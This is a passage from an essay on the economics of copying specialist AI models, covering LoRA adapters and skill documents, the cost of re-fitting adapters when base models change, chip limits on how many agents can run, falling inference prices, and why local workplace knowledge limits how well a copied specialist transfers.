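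Adapters needed far less capacity in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task and receives a reward for success. Even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on math problems. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the rewards provide, about one bit for each attempt marked right or wrong. In one of their experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, for a total of about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has roughly ten times that many numbers.

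What a model learns about one kind of work from a moderate number of examples will usually fit in an adapter. An adapter probably couldn't hold a whole new field learned from an enormous body of text, so the model's owner would have to copy the full weights. Nobody has measured which of these is closer to what a cardiologist learns in ten years.

### Many specialists on one server

Adapters also let a single server run many specialists at the same time. Multiplying an input *x* by the specialist's matrix gives

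(W + γBA)*x* = W*x* + γB(A*x*).

The first term on the right is the same calculation for every specialist made from that base model, so a server can load the base model once and run it on requests for many specialists together. For each request, it then computes the second term using that request's adapter and adds it to the first. This extra step is quick because A and B are thin. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, both work this way.

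By the count above, a rank-16 adapter for the eight-billion model takes up roughly 100 megabytes. A hundred of them would need about 10 gigabytes of memory on top of the base model's 16, compared with 1,600 gigabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned models. The server could use a tax adapter for one request and a cardiology adapter for the next.

The hundred specialists still share the server's computing time, so it can't answer more requests per second than before.

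### Skills written in words

A skill document needs no training. It gives a model written instructions, such as how to review code or which conventions to follow. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) describes such documents as usually a few hundred to a few thousand words long. The model reads the document as part of its prompt (the text it receives before it answers), which takes computing time at every use. But a person can check the document before trusting it, correct one line without retraining anything, and give the same text to a different model.

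Swadha and colleagues measured how much documents help a model with 323 tasks, each requiring several specific behaviors from one of 41 documents. A Qwen model scored 55.5% without the documents and 77.0% with them. They also trained adapters to reproduce the answers the model gave after reading a document. Without the document, these adapters kept only 47% to 58% of the improvement. So a document can work better than an adapter made from it, at least when people can write the skill down.

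The two carriers did well at different things in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which the player does household chores such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it on a shelf. A small Qwen model won about 25% of 134 unseen games. An adapter trained on 1,477 games played by an expert raised this to 81.3%. With the adapter, the model won every game in four of the six categories, including all those that involved heating, cooling or cleaning. It won none of the games that required two objects.

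Documents written for the same game had the opposite strengths. Using them, the model won 35% to 43% of the two-object games, because "go back for the second object" is easy to write and follow. It lost a quarter to a half of the heating, cooling and cleaning games, which require long, fixed sequences of steps.

A further test compared training a model to follow a rule with giving it the rule in writing. Swadha and colleagues trained two adapters to insert a pointless command at a particular moment in the game, and the model then did so in 87% and 85% of games. When they gave the model a document stating the rule, it followed it in only 3% and 19% of games. People can also have trouble applying what they read in a manual. But the models tested were small, and a larger one would probably follow written rules more reliably.

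### Identical weights, different behavior

Two instances with identical weights have the same abilities but won't always act the same, because their prompts may differ. In ALFWorld, the model with the adapter won 81.3% of games when it had no extra text. A 148-word document raised this to 85.8%, and an 847-word document lowered it to 71.6%. Swadha and colleagues suggest that a long text puts the model in a situation unlike its training, which included no such text. A company that moves a good specialist model to a new office and adds a long list of house rules to its prompt could make it worse at its job, even if its weights stay the same.

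A copy's usefulness also depends on its tools. A copied AI heart specialist that can search patient records at one hospital is less useful at another where it can't. Two instances of the same model can also answer the same question differently, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and often picks among them at random. An operator can remove most of this variation by making the model always choose the most likely word.

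A small difference can remain even then, because different machines round numbers differently. An operator may also store the weights less precisely to save memory. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 models on phones that held most of the weights in 8-bit form, half the precision used on the original machines. The phones reproduced the original probabilities almost exactly, but when two answers are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

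All of these differences are smaller than those between two people with the same training, and the operator controls most of them. Only copying the finished file guarantees the same skill, because training a model again can give a different result even with the same data and settings. Chen and colleagues found that two runs of the same training differed in accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

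### When the base model changes

An adapter fits only the base model it was trained on. In the formula above, B and A hold corrections to one particular W. If the developer replaces W, the same corrections are added to different numbers and may no longer work.

An old adapter often won't load on a new model. When Alibaba replaced Qwen3 with Qwen3.5, the smallest pair of models that Chen and colleagues studied went from 28 layers to 24, and the vocabulary grew from about 152,000 word pieces to 248,000. Three quarters of the new model's attention layers were of a different type, so many of the old adapter's matrices had nothing to attach to.

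An adapter can fail even when it loads. Chen and colleagues tested this with adapters trained to predict how 19 people would tag films. They moved each adapter from one version of a Qwen model to a later version with the same structure but further training. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6% overall, and it fell for 18 of the 19 people. After the move, 23% of the previously correct answers were wrong.

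Such replacements are common. Chen and colleagues report that the model Apple supplies on its devices changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, which is about once every four months. Apple's documentation ties each adapter to a particular version of the model. Making a new adapter takes far less work than training a new employee, but the simple picture of copying leaves out the need to repeat that work.

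A company that has its base model's weights can keep using the old version indefinitely, and its adapters will still fit, but it misses whatever the newer model does better. A company that rents a model can't do this once the developer withdraws it. *LORA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company must then retrain its adapters, and that privacy rules or licenses often make the original training data unavailable.

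A fully fine-tuned model avoids part of this problem because it contains its own base. The owner of the file can keep running it unchanged whatever the developer does, but its skill is no easier to move into a newer model.

### Retraining from a better starting point

If the training data still exists, the owner can train a new adapter. Training one is a small job, but some providers run thousands. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training 2,000 adapters, at about four hours each, would take 8,000 hours of processor time each time the base model changes.

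Their method, ReLoRA, shortens the work by reusing the old adapter. It starts the new one at

α*U* + β*O*,

where *O* is the old adapter and *U* is the change in the base model, compressed into the form of an adapter. A search on a small set of test examples picks the values of α and β. ReLoRA then trains the adapter as usual, but at first it penalizes moves far away from the starting point.

In the experiments, the best β was always between 1.4 and 1.9, and the best α between 0.1 and 0.7. The old adapter was therefore still useful, but it had to act more strongly to have the same effect on the new model.

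Across six tasks, ReLoRA took 5,437 minutes in total, while training new adapters from scratch took 12,628, or 2.3 times as long. ReLoRA was also slightly more accurate, averaging 89.9% against 88.8%. Much of the time saved came from reusing the old adapter, since just loading it onto the new model and training further was 1.9 times as fast as training from scratch.

Xu and colleagues report a larger speedup of up to 8.9 times, but only for reaching a target accuracy on one task. That figure implies that training from scratch took about 4,255 minutes to reach the target, which conflicts with the 2,791 minutes they list for the whole job in their table of total times. The figure of 2.3 is safer, but it comes from simulated updates, in which they trained a model a little further and kept its structure, so it doesn't apply to a change like the one from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5.

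### Converting the adapter directly

Converting an adapter by calculation alone, with no data or training, would be more convenient. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried this between models from different families in *Cross-LoRA*. Their method finds the main directions in which each model's weight matrices act, aligns the two sets, and projects the old adapter onto the new model. It takes about 20 minutes on one ordinary graphics processor.

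Xia and colleagues got weak results when they tested four models on four sets of questions. The largest relative gain over the unadapted model was 5.26%, but in 13 of the 16 cases the gain was below half a percent. They report an average gain of 0.85% for converted adapters, close to the 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the new model. But a plain average of the figures in their table gives about 0.7% for converted adapters and 1.3% for trained ones.

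The test was also unlikely to show a successful transfer, because the trained adapters themselves barely helped. In the one case where training helped a lot, with a gain of 7.7% on a commonsense test, the converted adapter gained only 0.2%. Xia and colleagues show that a converted adapter usually does no harm, but they don't show that it transfers the skill.

Conversion seems to work better between closely related models. Farhadzadeh and colleagues designed an adapter that can only strengthen or weaken features the base model already has, to make it easier to move. They tested it mainly on image generators. In one test, an art style moved from a version of Stable Diffusion to a related model scored 0.332 for image quality, compared with 0.331 for one trained directly on that model. However, an art style is much simpler to move than a surgeon's judgment.

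### Letting the old model teach the new one

Heirloom, a system built by Chen and colleagues, copies a skill without matching weights. It runs the old model with its adapter on a set of inputs and records the probability it assigned to each possible answer. It then trains a new adapter on the new base model to give the same answers. The process is close to an apprenticeship, but it takes less than an hour.

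They built Heirloom for phones, where an adapter may learn its owner's habits from private data that the phone later deletes. In the film-tagging test, it had the descriptions of films that each person had tagged but not the tags. They tried three changes of base model, with these results:

| Change of base model | Accuracy before | New model, general adapter | New model, Heirloom | New model, retrained with the tags |
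|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 57.2% |

The general adapter had learned the task from other people's tags, not the owner's, so the gap between it and Heirloom shows how much personal knowledge was transferred. Heirloom came within 1.7 points of full retraining each time. When the phone had kept none of its owner's history, the old model could label generic film descriptions instead, and accuracy stayed within 2 points of its previous level. On one phone, switching to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

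An existing method that maps old adapter weights onto the new model did badly on the same task. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published equations, and their version scored 8.9% on the Phi change, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. In these tests, it was much easier to transfer the old model's behavior than its adapter weights.

Heirloom copies the old model only approximately. The copy had about the same average accuracy, but it missed 13% to 15% of the questions the old model had answered correctly and made up for them by getting others right. It also tended to keep the old model's mistakes, since it learned to imitate that model rather than the person. For writing headlines, retraining on the person's own headlines worked clearly better than Heirloom.

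The old model must also still be running during the transfer. A phone still has the old model when an update arrives, but a company that rents its model needs to collect the answers before the developer switches that model off, because afterwards the company may have an adapter but no model to run it on. The tests covered models of up to about four billion weights and fairly simple tasks, so transferring a large specialist could be much harder.

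### Turning an adapter back into words

An owner might want to turn an adapter into a skill document, which doesn't depend on any particular base model. Swadha and colleagues tried to do this directly from the adapter's weights and mostly failed. Adapters for different skills were very similar, with only 11.6% of the variation in their weights specific to one skill. A program could identify which of many known skills an adapter held, but it could recover almost nothing of what the instructions said. This fits Sotala's condition that moving a single skill requires minds that are easy to understand.

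Observing the adapter's effect worked better. Swadha and colleagues gave a Claude model access to the small Qwen model with and without its ALFWorld adapter. Claude could run each version on the same game, compare their choices, and write a document of up to about 800 words explaining the difference. The Qwen model without the adapter then read the document and played the 134 test games.

The simplest version raised the win rate from 25% to 58%, which is 58% of the adapter's improvement. With a stronger Claude model and several rounds of revision based on practice games, the documents recovered 71%.

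The documents also helped models that couldn't load the adapter. One document raised a Llama model from 5% to 55% and another Qwen model from 2% to 66%. Any competent instructions would have produced part of this gain, because both models had been losing mostly by typing commands in a form the game didn't accept.

It is also doubtful that much of the skill came from the adapter. When Swadha and colleagues ran the same rounds of revision without an adapter, the resulting documents led to wins in 67% of games, compared with 65% with the adapter. Claude could work out how to do household chores from the game itself. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model can write useful instructions for a weaker one, but not that it can put an adapter's tacit skill into words.

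An adapter made a clear difference only when nobody could have guessed what it had learned. One such adapter converted software settings according to arbitrary conventions, including a fixed project name. Documents written by watching it led to exactly the right output only 21% of the time, compared with 0% for documents written by watching an unrelated adapter. Conventions like these are a large part of what a company teaches its new staff.

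## When copying is cheaper than training people

A hospital group that wants a heart specialist at each of a hundred hospitals can hire a hundred people, or it can pay for one specialist model and run a hundred copies. Somebody has to train each of the hundred people, and train a replacement whenever one leaves. The model needs training once, then occasional retraining, and somebody has to fit a copy to each hospital. Leaving out wages and running costs for now, the totals over *Y* years are

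people: *N*(*G* + *A*)(1 + *qY*)

copies: *F* + *kR* + *NA*′

*N* is the number of posts. For people, *G* is the cost of one person's general training, *A* is the local adaptation cost of getting a newcomer to work well in a particular hospital, and *q* is the share of staff who leave each year. Each post therefore needs one person at the start and, on average, *qY* replacements. For copies, *F* is the cost of training the model initially and *R* is the cost of each retraining. The owner retrains it *k* times, mostly because developers keep replacing base models. *A*′ is the local adaptation cost at each site.

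In a made-up example, 100 posts must be filled for five years. General training costs $80,000 a person, local adaptation costs $20,000, and 15% of staff leave each year. Training the first 100 people and 75 replacements costs 175 × $100,000 = $17.5 million. The model costs $2 million to train and $1 million for each of four retrainings, and fitting each of the 100 copies to a hospital costs $20,000, the same as for a person. The copies therefore cost $2 million + $4 million + $2 million = $8 million.

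Copies stay cheaper until local adaptation costs $115,000 per site. The general formula for this break-even point is

(*G* + *A*)(1 + *qY*) − (*F* + *kR*)/*N*.

The first part, $175,000 here, is the cost of filling one post with people for five years. The second part, $60,000 here, is each copy's share of the cost of training the model. With 1,000 posts, that share would fall to $6,000, and local adaptation would account for $20 million of the copies' $26 million total cost. So once enough copies share the training cost, the cost of each copy depends mostly on local adaptation. With 34 posts or fewer, copies would cost more than people even if local adaptation were free.

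Small changes to the example alter the result a good deal:

| Case | People | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $17.5 million | $8.0 million |
| Local adaptation costs $115,000 per copy | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| All 100 posts are in one workplace | $17.5 million | $6.0 million |
| Each retraining requires new local adaptation | $17.5 million | $16.0 million |
| Employer doesn't pay for general training | $3.5 million | $8.0 million |

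A hundred people in one workplace each have to learn how it works, while a hundred copies of a model can use the same notes. But if the model's local knowledge is in an adapter that stops working whenever the base model changes, the owner has to pay for the adapter five times. The break-even point then drops from $115,000 to $23,000, barely above the assumed cost. A firm that keeps its local knowledge in written documents may avoid most of this repeated expense.

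### Who saves the money

The table's last row matters most to an employer. Hospitals mostly hire people who have already finished their general training, so they pay only for local adaptation, which comes to $3.5 million in the example. A hospital group that paid for its own specialist model would spend $4.5 million more. If ten such groups shared one model, each would pay $0.6 million for training and $2 million for local adaptation, which is $0.9 million less than adapting new staff. This is one reason to expect specialist models to come from developers with many customers.

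Copying can save society money even where it doesn't save a single employer money, because somebody paid for the general training that the employer didn't pay for directly. The formula overstates this saving, though. A cardiologist who moves to another hospital takes her general training with her, so society pays for new training only when someone leaves the occupation. If 3% of staff leave the occupation each year and the other 12% change employers, using people costs society $12.7 million in the example, and using copies saves $4.7 million rather than $9.5 million. Copying also saves only on future training, since replacing a cardiologist who is already trained doesn't recover what her training cost.

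Wages change the comparison most. A hundred specialists paid an assumed $150,000 a year cost $75 million over five years, far more than any figure in the table. That salary already includes some return on the years people spent in training, so an employer who also added *G* would count it twice. Without *G*, people cost the employer $78.5 million. Copies cost $8 million plus five years of running costs for all hundred, so they are cheaper for the employer if each costs less than $141,000 a year to run.

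*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* also adds the cost of risk to both sides, since an unreliable system can cost a firm money through errors, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. Banerjee and Singh assume rather than show that the cost of AI capability grows no faster than the cost of human skill. Whether this is true depends heavily on what it costs to run the copies.

### Chips limit the number of copies

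Economists often describe AI as expensive to develop and cheap to replicate. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) writes in *AI and the Economy* that a trained model can often serve millions of users at minimal additional cost. This is a fair description of a model that answers occasional short questions, but an agent that works all day, as an employee does, ties up expensive hardware for as long as it runs.

Much of that hardware is memory. Instances on the same server can share one set of weights, but each needs its own KV cache, a record of the text it has already processed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of the tokens (pieces of words) that agents use are from text they have already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing this text costs much less than processing it again, but it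 still takes up fast memory, which is already scarce. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research organization Epoch AI in October 2025, estimated that OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to about 7 million workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives about 100,000. Because the results differ so much, these estimates are good for orders of magnitude at best.

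Capacity has grown quickly since then. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, because newer chips handle memory better. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate as the world's, its 7 million workers would have become roughly 30 million in a year, but that is a crude extrapolation.

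Li's index measures what chips can do in theory. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, and found that one of Nvidia's newest chips produced only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. One of these chips can run about eight times as many agents as a chip from Nvidia's previous generation, but a next-generation chip should run only about 2.2 times as many as the current one.

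*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a newer estimate of how many agents could run on the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye started from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They converted these shipments into chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using today's best models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

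At least one earlier guess was of the same order of magnitude. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that once AGI arrived, the available chips could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards at ten or more times human speed. Li and Bye also assume that every chip is in a working data center and runs only agents. In practice, construction delays could keep chips idle, and developers need many of them to train new models.

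No single company could run all of these agents either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A developer with a tenth of the chips could run 3 million to 17 million agents if it did no training. A company may run far fewer agents for its own work. Anthropic reported about 30,000 at a time on one of its internal platforms in September 2026.

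Hours of work are also a poor measure of useful output. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff, including two of the strongest then available, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. A hundred million agents that can do most of a job could not replace a hundred million employees, although they might greatly reduce the number of employees needed.

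Copying is therefore instant only for an owner with spare chips. Other owners have to wait for new chips or outbid someone else for them. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That is very fast for an industry, but far slower than copying a file, which takes seconds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that if demand outruns the supply of chips, access to the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will switch to smaller ones.

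Li and Bye's figures can also be used to roughly estimate what an agent costs to run. They calculate that if a fifth of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of the agents would be about 7 to 34 million. Dividing the revenue by the number of agents gives roughly $80,000 to $800,000 a year for an agent that runs continuously, or about $18,000 to $190,000 for the hours of one full-time employee. The break-even figure of $141,000 in the hospital example falls inside that range. The best agents can also do more work per hour than a person, so each finished task may cost much less. At current prices, though, an agent still costs far more to run than Patel's marginal copy that "costs pennies".

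### Is the cost of a finished task falling?

Prices for AI have fallen quickly, but studies disagree about how quickly. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. But price per token is a poor guide to what an employer pays, because a model that reasons at length may use many more tokens to finish the same task.

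In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance in knowledge, reasoning, math and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. However, much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from using more expensive models. A hospital can therefore buy last year's level of skill for much less this year, but its bill may not fall if it always wants the best model available.

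Luke Emberson and David Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), also published by Epoch AI, gives the highest recent estimate of how fast the cost per task is falling. They tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks and found that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese summary of the study, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of doctorate-level science. OpenAI's o3 model reached a certain score at about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later a newer model matched it at about 0.04 cents.

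Costs fall fastest when a skill is new, dropping by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a given score and by 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a new capability may be able to charge extra until rivals catch up, but they didn't test this explanation. They also point out that developers may train models to do well on these tests, and that a good test score isn't the same as useful work.

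Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He combined more than 21,000 posted prices with a capability score for each model to estimate the price per token of a fixed level of capability in each month. This price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide margin of error, but didn't fall from January to July 2026. The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the decline came from companies releasing better models at similar prices rather than cutting the prices of old ones.

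For completed tasks, Zhu concludes that the data don't establish any decline once quality is held constant. This doesn't refute Emberson and Roodman's result, which Zhu himself says his figures can't test. His figures cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for their level of performance in Emberson and Roodman's data. He also had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months.

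Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the buyer. Gundlach and colleagues, like Emberson and Roodman, measure the saving for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu measures prices across the whole market, including models that no bargain hunter would choose. A real employer probably saves less than Emberson and Roodman's buyer, because few employers switch models every few months.

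Moving a specialist to a cheaper base model usually means training a new adapter, at the retraining cost *R* from the formula. An owner who never retrains saves *kR* but stays on an old model, whose price hardly moves. An owner who retrains often can benefit from most of the fall in prices, but may also have to pay for local adaptation again. A cheap way to carry local knowledge from one model to the next could therefore reduce running costs as well as retraining costs.

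The cost of training the most advanced language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited by Hindustan Times. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can recover such costs only by selling a great deal of a model's work for more than the model costs to run.

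### Hanson's argument about wages

Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that competition would push the earnings of workers who can be copied down to the cost of running a copy. As Sotala summarizes his reasoning, if such a worker earns more than a copy costs to run, someone will make another copy for the profit. Each new copy adds to the supply of that kind of work and lowers its price, so copying stops only when a copy earns no more than its running cost.

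Hanson was thinking of uploads, which might own property and earn wages. A present-day model is paid nothing, and its owner charges customers for its work. The same reasoning applies if "wage" means the price of an hour of a copy's work, except that the copy's owner ends up with no profit.

Suppose a hundred copies each earn $150,000 a year and cost $10,000 to run, and customers always spend $15 million a year on this kind of work. Owners will keep adding copies until there are 1,500, each earning $10,000. Customers then get fifteen times as much work for the same money, but the owners earn nothing from the skill because the whole $15 million goes on running costs.

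Now suppose there are only enough chips for 300 copies. Each copy earns $50,000, so owners of copies will bid against one another for chips until running a copy also costs $50,000. The skill still earns its owner nothing, but now $12 million of the $15 million goes to the owners of the chips. Hanson expected something similar with land. In the passage Sotala quotes, billions of digital minds crowd into the space of a skyscraper and pay "astronomical rents that would exclude most humans."

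The second case looks more like the present. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI. But Li and Bye see a risk of a glut of agents unless demand grows even faster than it has so far. They estimate that leading developers' annual revenue will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year, well below the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion that the developers' chips would bring in at current prices. In a glut, prices would fall, and customers would gain at the expense of whoever had paid for the chips.

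Hanson's argument depends on competition. A company with sole access to a model's weights can run fewer copies to keep the price up, but only until a rival trains a comparable model or a developer releases one that anybody can run. The steep early fall in prices that Emberson and Roodman found would fit a series of short monopolies, but also ordinary engineering improvements that come quickly at first.

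The argument also assumes that copies can do the whole job. If they can, human specialists will have to find other work or accept pay close to the cost of a copy's electricity and hardware, which won't support a family. If copies can do only nine tenths of the job, the remaining tenth may limit how much anyone can produce, and the people who can do it may earn more than before. The same applies to anything else the copies need that is hard to duplicate, such as a hospital's patient records or its patients' trust.

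## Knowledge that belongs to one workplace

A cardiologist from another city may not know which laboratory results tend to come late, or why the clinic stopped prescribing a certain drug two years ago. A copied AI cardiologist would start with the same gaps. The argument from copying depends on a skill working as well in a new place as in the old one. Whether it does depends on how much of the job consists of this kind of local knowledge, and on how easily a model can acquire it.

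### The man on the spot

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central planning by the economist Hayek (1945), gives the best-known account of such knowledge. It separates scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place." Hayek's examples include a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows little except which temporary opportunities are open. He pointed out that even in ordinary jobs, people still have a great deal to learn after their theoretical training ends.

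Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have all the scientific knowledge, but he denied that any central office could have all the local knowledge. Local knowledge changes from day to day, and statistics can't capture it because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Those differences may determine what somebody should do. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave decisions that depend on local knowledge to the "man on the spot."

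A general AI model resembles Hayek's panel of experts. It may have learned from much of the published research on heart disease but know nothing about one clinic's habits. Part of Hayek's argument doesn't apply to a model that can be copied, however. A planner had to gather local facts centrally, whereas a hospital can let a copy of the model make decisions on site, once that copy has learned how the hospital works.

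### Why local information costs so much to move

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, a paper on innovation, von Hippel (1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use. A newcomer's local adaptation cost is then roughly the stickiness of everything they have to learn at the site.

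Information can be sticky because it is tacit, there is a lot of it, the recipient lacks the background to use it, or its holder charges for access. Transferring it can be expensive even when everyone cooperates. Von Hippel cites a 1977 study by David Teece of 26 projects that moved technology from one country to another. Passing on the know-how, excluding equipment and blueprints, made up 2% to 59% of a project's total cost, and 19% on average.

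His most useful evidence for thinking about AI comes from a study he did with Marcie Tyre of 27 breakdowns in machines that assemble circuit boards. The engineers who had designed the machines worked in a laboratory two to three hours' drive from the plant. They moved between the two about twice per problem on average, and seven times in one case. Nobody could tell which facts about the plant mattered until somebody had tried things out on the machine where it stood, although no single fact was hard to carry back to the laboratory. To diagnose every fault from there, the engineers would have needed information about practically everything in the plant.

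Von Hippel also explains why so much local information never gets written down. A manufacturer that expects to use the same fact with *n* customers has *n* times as much reason to put it into a reusable form as a customer has for a fact that matters only once. Makers of custom chips, for example, built the limits of their manufacturing process into design software. Their customers, who knew what their own products needed, used it to design the circuits themselves.

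AI developers face the same incentives. Thousands of hospitals will use general cardiology, so developers have good reason to train a model on it. The fact that one hospital's second-floor scanner drifts out of adjustment is useful only there, so it stays in a technician's head. But copying weakens this pattern within a single site, because a note about the scanner is worth writing if a hundred instances and all their successors will read it. A small clinic that runs one instance has less reason to write one.

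In a later paper, *Economics of Product Development by Users*, von Hippel (1998) observes that people who solve many problems of one type get better at it. He argues that sticky local information nonetheless shifts work to the people who have that information, even though the benefits of practice would seem to favor sending every problem to a specialist. A copied specialist can partly avoid this trade-off, since its owner can send a copy to the problem without taking the specialist away from anyone else.

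### What a newcomer has to learn

Situated knowledge comes in three kinds, which differ in how a model could get hold of them:

| Kind of knowledge | Example in a hospital | How a copy could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Written down at the site | Treatment rules, patient records | By reading it |
| Known to the staff but unwritten | Why the clinic stopped using a drug | By asking, or by piecing it together from old messages |
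| Found only by acting there | How a ward reacts to a new discharge routine | By trying things and keeping track of the results |

What people learn by acting goes out of date fastest, partly because their actions change the situation. Once staff on a ward are used to the new discharge routine, they may react differently to the next change. Similarly, Hayek's shipper can use his knowledge of a half-empty ship only until somebody fills it.

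Harry Collins, who studied the builders of the TEA laser, later divided tacit knowledge differently, by asking why people haven't put it into words. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but don't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or haven't realized anyone else needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains. A cyclist can't explain how she keeps her balance, though a scientist could in principle work it out. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules for using a language, belongs to a society, and Collins saw no way to write it down.

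A model can hold relational knowledge as soon as somebody supplies it. Most of the unwritten knowledge in a workplace is probably of this type, so the obstacle is getting busy people to explain things they take for granted. Somatic knowledge is hard to put into words because human self-knowledge is limited, but that limit doesn't necessarily apply to what a model's weights can store. With enough recordings to train on, a surgical robot could store a movement skill that neither its developers nor any surgeon could describe.

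Collective knowledge is the hardest kind for a machine to acquire. Language models are some evidence that it can be done, because they use language fluently although nobody gave them a full set of its rules. But they needed trillions of words to learn it. A ward with thirty staff produces very little text about when they mean "urgent" literally, and its customs may change before it has produced much more.

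### The same surgeon in different hospitals

A surgeon's skill does not seem fully portable between hospitals. Many heart surgeons in the United States work at several hospitals in the same year, which allowed Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, to compare their results across hospitals. According to the summary in Mourot (2024), *Should Top Surgeons Practice at Top Hospitals?*, a surgeon's performance at a hospital was associated with the number of operations done there, but not with the number done elsewhere.

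Sewing a vein onto a heart is much the same task everywhere, so local practice presumably helped in some other way, perhaps by making surgeons familiar with the team and its equipment. The correlation could also have arisen because hospitals sent more patients to surgeons who were already doing well there.

A later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, found a similar pattern after a new procedure was introduced. It followed 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 operations over ten years. Experience with the new procedure improved their performance more than experience with related ones, but the benefit was also more specific to the hospital where they had gained the experience.

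In Mourot's own results, the workplace mattered less for some surgeons than for others. She used records from Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, on about 111,000 patients who had heart bypass operations between 2011 and 2017. Surgeons with better survival rates did well at any hospital, while those with worse rates did much better at good hospitals than at bad ones. She attributes this to good surgeons causing fewer complications and good hospitals rescuing more of the patients who have them. She estimates that deaths within 30 days would fall by 20% if the weaker surgeons moved to the better hospitals.

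This is encouraging for copied specialists, because it suggests that a very good one would depend less on where it works. But Mourot measures the quality of a hospital, not how well the surgeon knows it. She also left out every pairing of surgeon and hospital with five or fewer operations in her data, and her data on surgeons' fees covered only a fifth of Medicare patients. Most of the surgeons she studied had therefore already operated at the hospital many times, so her results don't show how an excellent surgeon does in the first week there.

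The effect also appears in teaching. Mourot cites a 2013 study by the economist Kirabo Jackson, who estimated that between 10% and 40% of what looks like a teacher's individual quality comes from the match between that teacher and the school.

### Medical software in new hospitals

A surgeon who moves to another hospital keeps her general skill but has to build up local knowledge again. Predictive software can fail less obviously after a move, because what looked like general skill may have been specific to the hospitals where it was trained.

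The best-known case is a model that Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and published the results in 2021. They measured how often the model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but at Michigan the model achieved 63%. At the alarm setting the researchers studied, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised an alarm for 18% of all stays. Differences in how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis may account for some of the gap between their results.

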